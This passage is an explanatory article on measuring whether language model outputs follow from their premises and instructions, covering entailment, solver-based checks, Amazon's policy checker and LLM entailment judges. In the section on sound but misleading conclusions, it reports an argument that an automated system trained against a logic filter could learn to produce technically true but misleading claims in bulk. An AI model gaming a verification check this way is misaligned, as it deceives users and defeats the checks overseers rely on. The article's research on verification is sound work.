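# Measuring whether language model outputs are logically consistent with their instructions and premises

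## What does it mean for an output to follow from its instructions and premises?

A large language model is a program that produces text, usually in reply to text that someone supplies. The supplied text often contains premises, which are facts and rules to reason from, such as a shop's returns policy or the clauses of a contract. It often also contains instructions about the reply, such as how long it may be. Logical consistency testing tries to check whether the model's conclusions follow from the premises, and whether they contradict the premises, the instructions, or one another. Researchers have tried it with logic solvers, with a second language model acting as judge, with sets of related questions whose answers should be logically compatible, and with numerical measures borrowed from fuzzy logic and probability theory. These methods all rely on a few concepts from logic, and the literature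 uses the word "consistency" for several of them, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Entailment, consistency and the three verdicts

A model's premise set is the facts and rules that someone gives it to reason from. A premise set entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* illustrates this with university fees. If high fees mean that only the rich will enroll, and we charge high fees, then only the rich will enroll. The premises entail this conclusion even if the first one is false, because entailment depends only on what would follow if they were all true.

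A set of statements is consistent when there is at least one situation in which all of them are true. Logicians also say satisfiable. (Strictly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) keeps "consistent" for sets from which nobody can derive both a sentence and its negation. In the classical logic of that entry the two notions pick out the same sets, so one word will do.)

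Entailment and consistency are two sides of one relation. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the denial of the conclusion are inconsistent. This is convenient for testing, because a program that can only answer "can all of these be true together?" can also decide whether something follows, and solver checks work this way. The tester asks twice, once with the conclusion denied and once with it asserted, and for a consistent premise set there are three possible verdicts:

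- The conclusion is entailed: adding its denial to the premises produces a contradiction.
- The conclusion is refuted: adding the conclusion itself produces a contradiction.
- The conclusion is undetermined: the premises are compatible with it and with its denial.

Benchmarks usually label these true, false and unknown. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives an example in which metals conduct electricity, anything made of iron is metal, and nails are made of iron. It follows in three steps that "Nails cannot conduct electricity" is false. Without the premise about nails, the right answer is "unknown". A model that still answers "false", based on the common knowledge that nails conduct electricity, gets the question wrong even though its answer is true of real nails.

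### The refund example

Take a shop with two rules and one customer.

- Rule 1: No refund after 30 days.
- Rule 2: Members always get a refund.
- Fact 1: Ana is a member.
- Fact 2: Ana bought 45 days ago.

If we read both rules literally, with no unwritten exceptions, and leave out Fact 1 for now, Rule 1 and Fact 2 entail that Ana gets no refund. This inference also relies on an unstated premise, that 45 is more than 30. People supply such premises without noticing, but a logic program needs them to be stated or built in. The premises refute "Ana gets a refund" and leave "the order shipped from Lisbon" undetermined. Less obviously, they also entail that Ana is not a member, since members always get a refund and she gets none.

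If Fact 1 is put back, a shop assistant would probably withdraw "no refund", or decide that the management meant Rule 2 as an exception to Rule 1. In classical logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows after more are added, a property the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as weakening. So "no refund" still follows, and now "refund" does too. The same property produces an odd inference that Cheng and colleagues list among the rules of conditional reasoning: if a struck match will light, then a struck match that has been soaked in water will light. Ordinary speakers allow for unstated exceptions but classical logic does not, and this difference causes quite a lot of the trouble in testing models against logic.

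No situation makes all four statements true. Any three of them, though, are consistent:

| Statement left out | What the other three entail about Ana |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 | She gets a refund, 45 days on |
| Rule 2 | She gets no refund, although a member |
| Fact 1 | She gets no refund and is not a member |
| Fact 2 | She gets a refund and did not buy more than 30 days ago |

A minimal inconsistent set is a contradictory set that becomes consistent when any one of its statements is removed. This one has four statements. In each row, the three remaining statements entail that the missing one is false, so logic alone gives no reason to blame one statement rather than another. A checker that compares statements only two or three at a time will miss the contradiction.

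### Why everything follows from a contradiction

With all four statements in place, a short derivation leads somewhere unexpected:

1. Ana gets no refund. (Rule 1 and Fact 2)
2. Ana gets a refund. (Rule 2 and Fact 1)
3. Ana gets a refund, or the order shipped from Lisbon. (From line 2, since an "or" statement is true as soon as one side is.)
4. The order shipped from Lisbon. (From lines 3 and 1: line 1 rules out the refund, which leaves the other side.)

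Nothing in the premises concerns shipping, and the same argument would prove any other statement, including "the order did not ship from Lisbon". Logicians call the principle that contradictory premises entail every statement explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. It adds that nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted the principle, which became standard only when logic became mathematical at the end of the nineteenth century.

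The definition of entailment also implies, without any derivation, that contradictory premises entail every conclusion. An entailment fails only if the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, and contradictory premises can never all be true. Some logicians object that the conclusion ought to have something to do with the premises. In an example from the entry on classical logic, someone whose premises imply both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it is not has learned that something is wrong with the premises, not that the economy is sound. Paraconsistent logics accommodate this objection by not letting a contradiction entail everything.

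Contradictory premises make the three verdicts useless to a tester. They entail and refute every conclusion, so a test that checks only whether a conclusion follows will approve anything the model writes. According to the entry on paraconsistent logic, computers commonly store contradictory information, because of mistakes in data entry or because it came from several sources. A premise set is consistent exactly when at least one sentence does not follow from it, so a tester who suspects the premises could check whether they entail an unrelated sentence, such as one about Lisbon.

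### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A conclusion can follow from the premises, avoid contradicting them, agree with the model's other answers, and be true. It can also have some of these properties without the others, and a few of these cases cause confusion.

In the consistent version of the refund case, without Fact 1, "The order shipped from Lisbon" contradicts nothing, but it does not follow either. A test that looks only for contradictions would miss it. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to detect false or unsupported output, calls this "baseless information" and separates it from output that contradicts or misreads its input. "Ana gets no refund" does follow, but it may still be false, for example if someone entered the wrong purchase date. Entailment guarantees a true conclusion only when every premise is true.

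Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other requires no premises. If a model answers "no" to "does Ana get a refund?" and "yes" to "does the shop owe Ana her money back?", at least one answer is wrong whatever the refund policy is. For contradictions within a single reply, *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, asks its annotators to find two specific passages about the same object that cannot both be true under the same conditions, and requires that the reply never withdraws either. A reply that identifies a bronze vessel as a *zun* and then gives *ding* as its final answer counts as a contradiction. "Members get a refund, other customers do not" doesn't count, because the conditions differ.

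A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats, for example with the options shuffled. One question concerned a pregnant patient being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B switched between answers as the order changed, while the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would count one error for each model and not distinguish between them. On Med-HALT, the medical test that included this question, overall accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between formats, but the chosen answer changed on more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, models mostly repeated the same wrong answer across formats. The models are small and old by current standards,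 so the percentages are probably a poor guide to today's systems, but the distinction between unstable and repeated errors does not depend on them. Ganesh and colleagues also found that existing hallucination detectors mainly detect whether an answer is stable, which is a problem for anyone using them to check whether it is correct.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with what the user supplied or with the rest of the output. It divides faithfulness errors into instruction inconsistency, context inconsistency and logical inconsistency. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the same division, and a dataset published in October 2026 with *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses most of it. The label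 "context inconsistency" is loose, because on a natural reading it covers both a reply that contradicts its source and one that only goes beyond it.

### Instructions are not premises

"Summarize the following news within 38 words" appears among the examples in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. It is neither true nor false, so no premise can entail or contradict it in the sense defined above. A reply complies with it or violates it. To bring logic to bear, a tester first has to rewrite it as a condition on outputs: "the summary has at most 38 words". Any particular summary makes that statement true or false. The notion of consistency then carries over, because a set of instructions is consistent when at least one possible output meets all the conditions together. (What to do with instructions that conflict is a problem of its own.)

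The rewriting involves choices. "No refund after 30 days" can be a premise, a fact about the shop's policy that the model should reason from, or an instruction never to grant such a refund. If the four refund statements are all premises, they entail everything, because they contradict each other. If the two rules are instead orders, to refuse anyone who bought more than 30 days ago and to grant every member's request, they entail nothing, but no reply to Ana can comply with both. Some conditions are also easier to write down than others. *HAD* includes format, length, subject and tone among the requirements an output can fail. A few lines of code can count words, but friendliness is a matter of degree, and a plain true or false may be the wrong kind of answer to whether a reply is friendly enough.

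### Two kinds of number between 0 and 1

Many tests report a score instead of a verdict, and the score can mean different things. It may be a credence, the probability a model gives to a statement that is either true or false. For example, if the date on Ana's receipt is smudged, a model might give probability 0.7 to the statement that she bought her shoes more than 30 days ago. A clean copy of the receipt would settle the question. The score may instead be a degree of truth, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a vague statement holds. If the shop refuses to take back worn shoes and Ana wore hers for one afternoon, one might say that "the shoes are worn" holds to degree 0.3. No further document would settle this question, because the word "worn" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* introduces degrees of truth with statements like "Petr is young".

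Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B, and is commonly taken to be the smaller of the two. The probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, give the example of sunshine at noon followed by rain at midnight. Knowing how likely each event is does not settle how likely both are, because the two may be connected. If each has probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, whereas taking the smaller of two degrees of 0.5 always gives 0.5.

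The verdict "undetermined" is different from both numbers. Given only Rule 1 and Rule 2, with no facts about Ana, "Ana gets a refund" is undetermined. A model might still reasonably give it a high credence based on what it has learned about shops and customers. The verdict would stay the same however confident the model became, because it depends only on what follows from the premises.

### The kinds of consistency that researchers distinguish

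*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some papers never define it, and some definitions contradict each other. The review divides consistency into logical and non-logical types. Logical types include negational consistency (if a statement is true, its negation is false), symmetric consistency (swapping two input texts does not change the answer) and transitive consistency (if X leads to Y and Y to Z, then X leads to Z). Non-logical types include moral consistency (keeping to compatible moral values across situations) and norm consistency (applying the same norms to similar cases). Semantic consistency, giving the same answer to questions that mean the same, is among the most widely studied types.

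Cheng and colleagues divide the field differently, into negation, implication, transitivity, factuality and compositional consistency, which means staying consistent when combining several facts and rules. They treat factuality as part of logical consistency, while conceding that agreeing with single facts in a knowledge base differs from not contradicting oneself. Novikova and colleagues keep factual consistency separate from the logical types, and warn that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. Separating them seems better, because comparing an answer with other answers cannot establish whether it matches the world.

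Most of their examples are inconsistent sets of answers, in the sense used above. Llama 2, a model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Macaw, an earlier question-answering model, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, then denied that a magpie has wings. The names of the types mainly reflect how many answers it takes to expose the contradiction. It takes two in the albatross example and three in the magpie example, where any two of the answers are compatible.

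This affects how tests are designed, including recent ones. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asks a model three moral questions about one scenario, has software agents and human annotators translate the three replies into modal logic (a logic with symbols for "must" and "may"), and compares the replies in pairs. The survey classed moral consistency as non-logical, but this paper treats it formally, so the boundary between the groups is not very firm. Comparing replies in pairs will miss any contradiction that appears only when all three are taken together. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) categorizes consistency in yet another way. In its tests, a model produces something, such as an altered multiple-choice question or a line of reasoning, and then solves or assesses it. A model can be very consistent in one of the paper's categories and unstable in another, which is a reason to distrust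 any single "consistency score".

Consistent answers can still be false, so the case for measuring consistency is strongest where nobody can check the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers models that may be better than any human judge, and questions, such as forecasts, whose answers do not exist yet. Its test has the form P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …). This means that whenever the inputs satisfy a relation P that people can verify, the model's outputs f(x) must satisfy a relation Q that the true answers would have to satisfy. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and anyone could see a violation years before the first match. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far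 stronger than any human player, on positions without pawns or castling, where turning or mirroring the board does not change the correct evaluation. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.5. No human could say what the right evaluation was, but at least one of the two had to be badly wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which. They mainly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is an error, and accepted that they would miss other errors as a result.

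## Can a logic solver check whether a conclusion follows?

A logic solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and works out whether they can all be true together. It can't read English, so checking a model's conclusion also takes a translator, and in recent work the translator is nearly always a language model. The procedure has three steps:

1. The translator turns the premises and the conclusion into formulas.
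2. The tester runs the solver on the premises plus the denied conclusion. If the set is contradictory, the conclusion follows. If it isn't, the solver can usually produce a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
3. The tester runs the solver again with the conclusion itself instead of its denial, which separates refuted conclusions from undetermined ones.

### The refund example in formulas

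Most of this work uses first-order logic, which has symbols for "every" (∀) and "some" (∃) as well as for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Leaving out Fact 1, the premises become:

- Rule 1: ∀x (days(x) > 30 → ¬Refund(x)). If more than 30 days have passed since customer x's purchase, x gets no refund.
- Rule 2: ∀x (Member(x) → Refund(x)). If x is a member, x gets a refund.
- Fact 2: days(ana) = 45.

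Suppose a model concludes that Ana gets no refund. Rule 1 and Fact 2 give ¬Refund(ana), so adding the denial of the conclusion, Refund(ana), to the premises produces a contradiction, which shows that the conclusion follows. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3, have arithmetic built in, so the tester doesn't have to add the premise that 45 is more than 30. Many solvers also list the statements that produced the contradiction, so a reader can see that the conclusion follows from Rule 1 and Fact 2 without Rule 2.

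| Model's conclusion | Premises plus its denial | Premises plus the conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets no refund | Contradictory | Possible | Entailed |
| Ana is not a member | Contradictory | Possible | Entailed |
| Ana gets a refund | Possible | Contradictory | Refuted |
| The order shipped from Lisbon | Possible | Possible | Undetermined |

If the solver finds a contradiction in both queries, the premises contradict each other, as they do once Fact 1 is added back. A tester who runs only the first query won't detect this.

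Sometimes the solver returns no verdict. First-order logic is semi-decidable (*FOL-Traces*, 2025), so a solver with enough time could confirm any conclusion that follows from the premises, but it might run forever on one that doesn't. Testers set a time limit, and a solver that reaches it reports "unknown". This result is easy to misread because benchmarks also use "unknown" for a definite finding, that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

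### Early systems

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did much to establish this approach. The dataset has about 500 short stories with roughly 2,400 premises and 1,400 conclusions, and experts also wrote the premises and conclusions as formulas. Some language models did very badly on it. According to Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B chose the right verdict 33.63% of the time after seeing eight worked examples, while guessing among true, false and unknown would give 33.33%.

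Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, use a language model only to translate the problem into a formal language and leave the deduction to a solver. Logic-LM can translate into four kinds of formal language, and it revises translations that the solver rejects. LINC uses first-order logic and the theorem prover Prover9. It samples several translations from one model, runs the prover on each, and takes the majority result.

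Later systems apply the same idea to a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, translate each step of a written chain of reasoning into logic and identify the premises it needs. Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025) translate arguments into logic and use a solver to detect fallacies. They report F1 scores of 78% on one dataset and 80% on another. F1 combines the share of fallacies caught with the share of flagged arguments that were fallacious.

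### How translations go wrong

The solver's verdict is exact only for the formulas it receives, and models can make mistakes when they translate text into formulas. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists the usual ones: models confuse "every" with "some", drop or invert a negation, misuse a connective, leave out a premise, or add a clause that the text doesn't support.

Suppose the translator writes Rule 2 backwards, as ∀x (Refund(x) → Member(x)), which means that only members get refunds. "Ana gets no refund" still follows, because it doesn't depend on Rule 2. But the verdict on "Ana is not a member" changes from entailed to undetermined. A tester who checked only the first conclusion would have no reason to suspect the translation.

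A translation can also be faithful to every sentence and still leave out background knowledge that a human reader would supply. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. A solver finds "Harry gains knowledge" undetermined, because nobody stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Some systems, including that of Lalwani and colleagues, have a model select background statements before translating. This helps, but the conclusion then depends partly on premises that weren't in the original text.

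The choice of vocabulary can also cause errors. If the translator uses NoRefund(x) in Rule 1 and Refund(x) in Rule 2, the solver treats them as unrelated properties unless another formula connects them. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of translation in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* and show that even a simple sentence can be translated in several ways. "Every student passed some exam" can become a relation between students and exams, a single property of having passed some exam, or a statement about grades. All of these are defensible, but a translator who picks the single property can't later express which exam a student passed. Brunello and colleagues recommend choosing the vocabulary separately from translating the sentences. FoVer, a 2025 system by Pei and colleagues for verifying a model's reasoning, roughly does this by having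 the model choose the vocabulary before it writes any formulas.

### Measuring the errors

The easiest measurement is to compare the solver's verdict with the known answer. Most papers do this, but a wrong formula can still give the right verdict, as the backwards Rule 2 showed. When FOLIO was built, a theorem prover filtered out examples whose formulas gave the wrong verdict, yet several later analyses found wrong formulas among those that remained. Brunello and colleagues found enough of them in FOLIO and another dataset, MALLS, to substantially skew the reported performance of models, and they released corrected versions of both.

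A stricter test uses a solver to check whether the model's formula and a reference formula are true in exactly the same situations. Both formulas must use the same vocabulary, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether two differently named symbols mean the same thing. The test also assumes that the sentence has one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. Clark and Katz cite human audits in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

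Clark and Katz collected translations from three small open models and compared them with reference formulas. Between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations matched on ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, three established benchmarks written in simple, regular English. Only 23.1% matched on LongFaithCheck, their own set of longer sentences, where 1,288 of the 3,000 outputs weren't well-formed formulas. These models are far weaker than current ones. Brunello and colleagues conclude that frontier reasoning models do well when given the vocabulary, so 23.1% is a poor estimate for a system built today.

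Small error rates still add up. If a translator gets each rule right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its translation of a ten-rule policy will contain at least one mistake about 40% of the time. These mistakes will affect any single verdict less often, because a conclusion usually depends on only a few of the rules.

### Catching mistranslations

If several translations of a sentence agree, this is some evidence that they're right. LINC compares only their verdicts, so two different wrong formulas can agree by chance. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares the formulas themselves. When two candidates differ, a solver finds a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a language model uses it to choose between them. For the two versions of Rule 2, one such situation is a customer who gets a refund without being a member. It's much easier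 to judge whether the shop's rule allows that than to inspect two formulas. Neither method catches a mistake that all the translations share.

Back-translation turns the formula back into English and compares the result with the original text, or translates that English into a second formula and compares the two formulas. It has performed poorly in tests. Clark and Katz took correct formulas, changed one detail in each, and tested whether various methods could tell the altered formulas from the correct ones. On ProofWriter, a round trip from formula to English and back accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. This is unsurprising, because a faithful round trip preserves errors. The backwards Rule 2 becomes "everyone who gets a refund is a member", which becomes the same backwards formula, so the check passes. On the longer sentences of LongFaithCheck,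 a majority vote of three models using this method rejected nearly everything, including 99.1% of the correct formulas, presumably because translation kept introducing changes.

*QMFOL* (2026) generates reasoning benchmarks from logical formulas. It has a model express the formulas in English, translates the English back into formulas, and keeps the problem only if a theorem prover still reaches the original verdict. This probably removes many broken problems, but it misses any mistake that leaves the verdict unchanged.

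Asking a language model whether a formula matches its sentence worked better than translating the formula into English and back, for both short and long sentences. On the long sentences in LongFaithCheck, the best of the three small models that Clark and Katz tried as judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the ones altered to be incorrect.

Their own method, FOL-Proof, reaches its verdict without using a language model. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar of English, to derive the possible readings of a sentence, converts each reading into a formula by fixed rules, and checks with Z3 whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the resulting formulas. If the grammar can't handle the sentence, or the search runs out of time, the program abstains, as it did on 22% of ProofWriter's own reference formulas. It made no errors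 in the altered-formula tests, and on translations produced by models it agreed with the reference at least 99.7% of the time. The few disagreements included some sentences of the form "Some A is not P", for which it accepted a formula meaning that no A is P. The grammar permits that reading, but people would hardly ever intend it.

When translations feed into a deduction, abstaining leaves many questions unanswered, because one unapproved premise blocks the whole problem. When Clark and Katz passed only fully approved problems to a reasoning program, every answer was correct on all three established benchmarks, but about 75% of ProofWriter's questions, 43% of PrOntoQA's and 30% of RuleTaker's went unanswered. When the program instead used the first translation that would run, without checking it, it got 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions right, compared with 25.5% with checking, but about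 one in seven of its answers were wrong.

It's unclear how well FOL-Proof would transfer to ordinary documents. Each benchmark needed its own conversion rules, which a language model helped to write, and the program has no general way to handle synonyms. For example, it would not match Refund(x) to "gets her money back". A returns policy written by several people over several years would be a harder test than any of these benchmarks.

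### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a solver-based check for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first version November 2025) describes how it works. A language model translates the policy document into rules once, in advance, and people who know the policy can review and correct them. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models each translate the exchange into premises (what the customer said) and a claim (what the chatbot concluded). An SMT solver compares the three translations, then checks the claim against the rules.

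The check returns "Valid" if the claim follows from the rules and premises, "Invalid" if they refute it, and "Satisfiable" if they do neither. It returns "Impossible" if the customer's premises contradict the rules. It can also return no verdict on the claim, for instance because the three translations disagree or the text doesn't fit the policy's vocabulary.

The paper's main example is a park that charges $50 for admission, with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy for 60 cents and spend as a dollar. Using credits reduces the maximum discount from 40% to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she can't. Without credits, admission comes to $35.75 with tax, so she is 35 cents short. If she buys $15 of credits for $9, it comes to $35.34 and she gets in. The solver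 found both cases and returned "Satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. (One could argue that the answer is simply wrong, because she asked whether she could visit and nothing prevents her from buying credits. The formulas leave the purchase open instead of treating it as her choice.)

To evaluate the check, An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They created faulty answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set had 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They ran each method three times on every answer, for 1,689 decisions per method, without anyone having reviewed the rules.

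| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers wrongly approved (of 558) | Soundness | Recall | Failed to formalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5 |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 1 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 18.6% | 1,149 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | – |

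"Soundness" has an unusual definition here: the share of all decisions, including rejections, that are not wrong approvals. A program that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. Of the approved answers, 94.4% were right, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Someone who saw "99.4% soundness" on a product page would probably think that 99.4% of approved answers were right.

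Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. The share of approved answers that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Much of the gain in soundness therefore came from approving fewer answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the answers that aren't approved. An and colleagues intend to send these back to the chatbot for revision or on to a human, so a recall of 14.9% means a lot of extra work but few misled customers.

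LINC and Logic-LM failed to formalize 41% and 68% of the cases, respectively. The comparison may be unfair to them, because both translate the background knowledge and the question together for each problem, while Amazon's check uses rules it has already translated and repaired. Amazon also sells the system it was comparing with them, and it hasn't released the extended dataset it used. The paper lists as a limitation that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

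Human review of the rules seems to help. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, the check with unreviewed rules approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 answers that weren't valid. After reviewers spent several person-hours revising the rules, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. This is weak evidence that the error rate is near zero, because only 18 answers could have been wrongly approved and only about a third of the tests were held back from the reviewers. It is stronger evidence that the revision increased recall, the share of valid answers approved.

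Better translation alone couldn't have solved some of the problems the reviewers found. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but it's unclear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway. Three models might well translate this the same way, and the check would then report full confidence. That confidence is only the share of translations that agree, not the probability that the airline owes the refund or intended that reading.

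*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks contracts against a company's negotiating policy. It also turns the policy into rules, but a language model answers small factual questions about the contract instead of translating it into formulas. A program then applies the rules to the answers. A lawyer should find a wrong answer about a clause much easier to spot than a wrong formula.

### Exceptions and vague words

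The Ryanair policy also says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it later lists exceptions. The translator turned both passages into rules without exceptions. In one test question, the airline had denied a passenger boarding. The chatbot correctly answered that a refund was due, but the check returned "Impossible". This is the same problem as in the full refund example, which includes Fact 1, but in a real document. An and colleagues describe it as a recurring pattern.

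If we add the exception to Rule 1, making it "no refund after 30 days, unless the customer is a member", Ana gets her refund because she is a member. But if we leave out Fact 1 again, the premises don't establish whether she is a member, so "Ana gets no refund" no longer follows and the verdict is undetermined. A shop assistant who saw no membership card would refuse the refund. For a solver to reach the same result, someone has to state that Ana isn't a member, and do the same for every other exception in the policy.

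Other kinds of logic handle this better by letting a general rule apply until there is evidence of an exception. Catala, a programming language for translating statutes into code, works similarly. But its users write the law in Catala themselves, so a person still has to recognize which sentence is an exception to which.

Translating a vague word into logic requires a decision that the text doesn't contain. If the shop refuses worn shoes, Worn(shoes) has to be true or false, so the translator must decide whether wearing them indoors for one afternoon counts. An SMT solver can handle numbers, so it could store a degree of wear such as 0.3, but the refund rule would still need a cutoff. Either way, the solver applies exactly the line that someone chose, and its verdict doesn't show that the case was close.

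### Conclusions that follow and still mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that solver checks have a deeper problem, because even a sound conclusion can mislead. They call a conclusion sound if it follows from true premises, and argue that people infer more from a sentence than it strictly entails.

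In the paper's main example, a fact-checker knows only that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Someone claims that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. This follows from what the fact-checker knows, so a solver would approve it. But readers would typically conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, and nothing the fact-checker knows supports that. A chatbot could mislead Ana in the same way by telling her that either she gets no refund or the shop will send her a voucher. The premises entail this, but Ana would think she might get a voucher.

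Their other examples work similarly. From the same fact about France, a solver would approve "if interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%". People tend to infer from this that lower interest rates would prevent the increase. The solver would also approve "it is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", which makes a settled matter sound doubtful. Chan and colleagues rely on existing research in psychology and linguistics for evidence that people draw these inferences. They report no experiment of their own, so it's an open question how often real claims mislead in this way.

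They consider the objection that liars prefer plain falsehoods to clever "or" statements, and reply that an automated system trained to get past a logic filter could learn to produce technically true but misleading claims in bulk. They also consider the objection that users could read the derivations and judge for themselves, and reply that many users may not be able to do this, especially at scale.

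The best reply is probably that the solver makes no mistake in any of these cases, because the claims do follow. If a fact-checker cares about what a claim conveys as well as what it entails, the translation should include the conveyed part, and the solver will then reject the claim. The example about interest rates supports this reading, because it works only if the translator renders "if" as →, which is true whenever its second half is true and so is a poor match for the English word. But somebody then has to decide what a sentence conveys beyond what it entails, and speakers can take that part back ("or other countries, I don't remember which").

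Chan and colleagues want a language model to do this, and they warn against training models to conform strictly to formal logic because that could destroy their ability to recognize implied meaning. In their proposed method, called claim expansion, a model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, formal logic checks each one against the known facts, and the claim's score is the share that pass. The tariff claim would lose points because nothing supports the inference about other countries. But the method seems to have a flaw, because "it is possible that B" doesn't follow from "A or B" in standard modal logic, as the paper itself notes. If a trusted source had said that tariffs would rise for France or Germany, a claim that repeated it word for word would lose points too. Expanding the source in the same way would presumably fix this, but then the language model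 would be determining what both texts mean, and the solver would only compare the results.

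## Can a language model judge whether a conclusion follows?

If a language model has to interpret the text anyway, a tester could skip the formulas and ask it directly whether the conclusion follows. A model used this way, called an entailment judge, takes the premises and conclusion in ordinary language and returns a verdict or a score. It doesn't need a fixed vocabulary or a list of background facts, but unlike a solver, it can make mistakes in the logic itself.

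### Classifiers and prompted models

Before general-purpose language models were good enough to judge whether a conclusion follows, researchers trained classifiers to do it. People label many sentence pairs as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and a model learns to predict the labels, which correspond roughly to entailed, refuted and undetermined. This task is called natural language inference. The classifiers take little compute to run, but their training pairs are mostly short, so they are better suited to judging whether one sentence follows from another than whether a conclusion follows from a ten-page policy.

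Testers now often prompt a general model instead. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for either a yes or no, or one of seven labels from "Very Likely" to "Very Unlikely", which it converts to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting. A judge might give 0.85 to the conclusion "Sarah is going for an evening run".

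The most natural reading of this 0.85 is as a credence, meaning how likely Sarah is to go running if the premises are true. The paper instead calls it the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, and justifies it by the fuzziness of natural language. But under the strict definition the premises don't entail that she goes running, because she might stretch and go home. The number isn't a degree of truth either, because whether she goes running isn't vague.

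The difference between likelihood and entailment matters for undetermined conclusions. Asked whether Ana's order shipped from Lisbon, a judge that rates likelihood might answer "Neutral", which is scored as 0.5, while one that checks for entailment should give 0. With yes-or-no answers, "no" covers both refuted and undetermined conclusions, so a tester who needs to tell them apart has to ask a second question, as with a solver.

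### From one verdict to a whole argument

Models usually reach a conclusion in several steps, and an early mistake can carry through to the later ones. In an example from the same paper, a model is given x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 but miscopies the fraction as 3/5. It then multiplies out to get 5x = 9x − 20, instead of 9x − 21, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows from the one before it, but the answer to the original problem is 14.

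There are three simple ways to check such a chain with a judge:

- Show it the whole chain and ask for a verdict on every step.
- Check each step against everything that came before. In the example, x = 5 passes, because it follows from the faulty equation.
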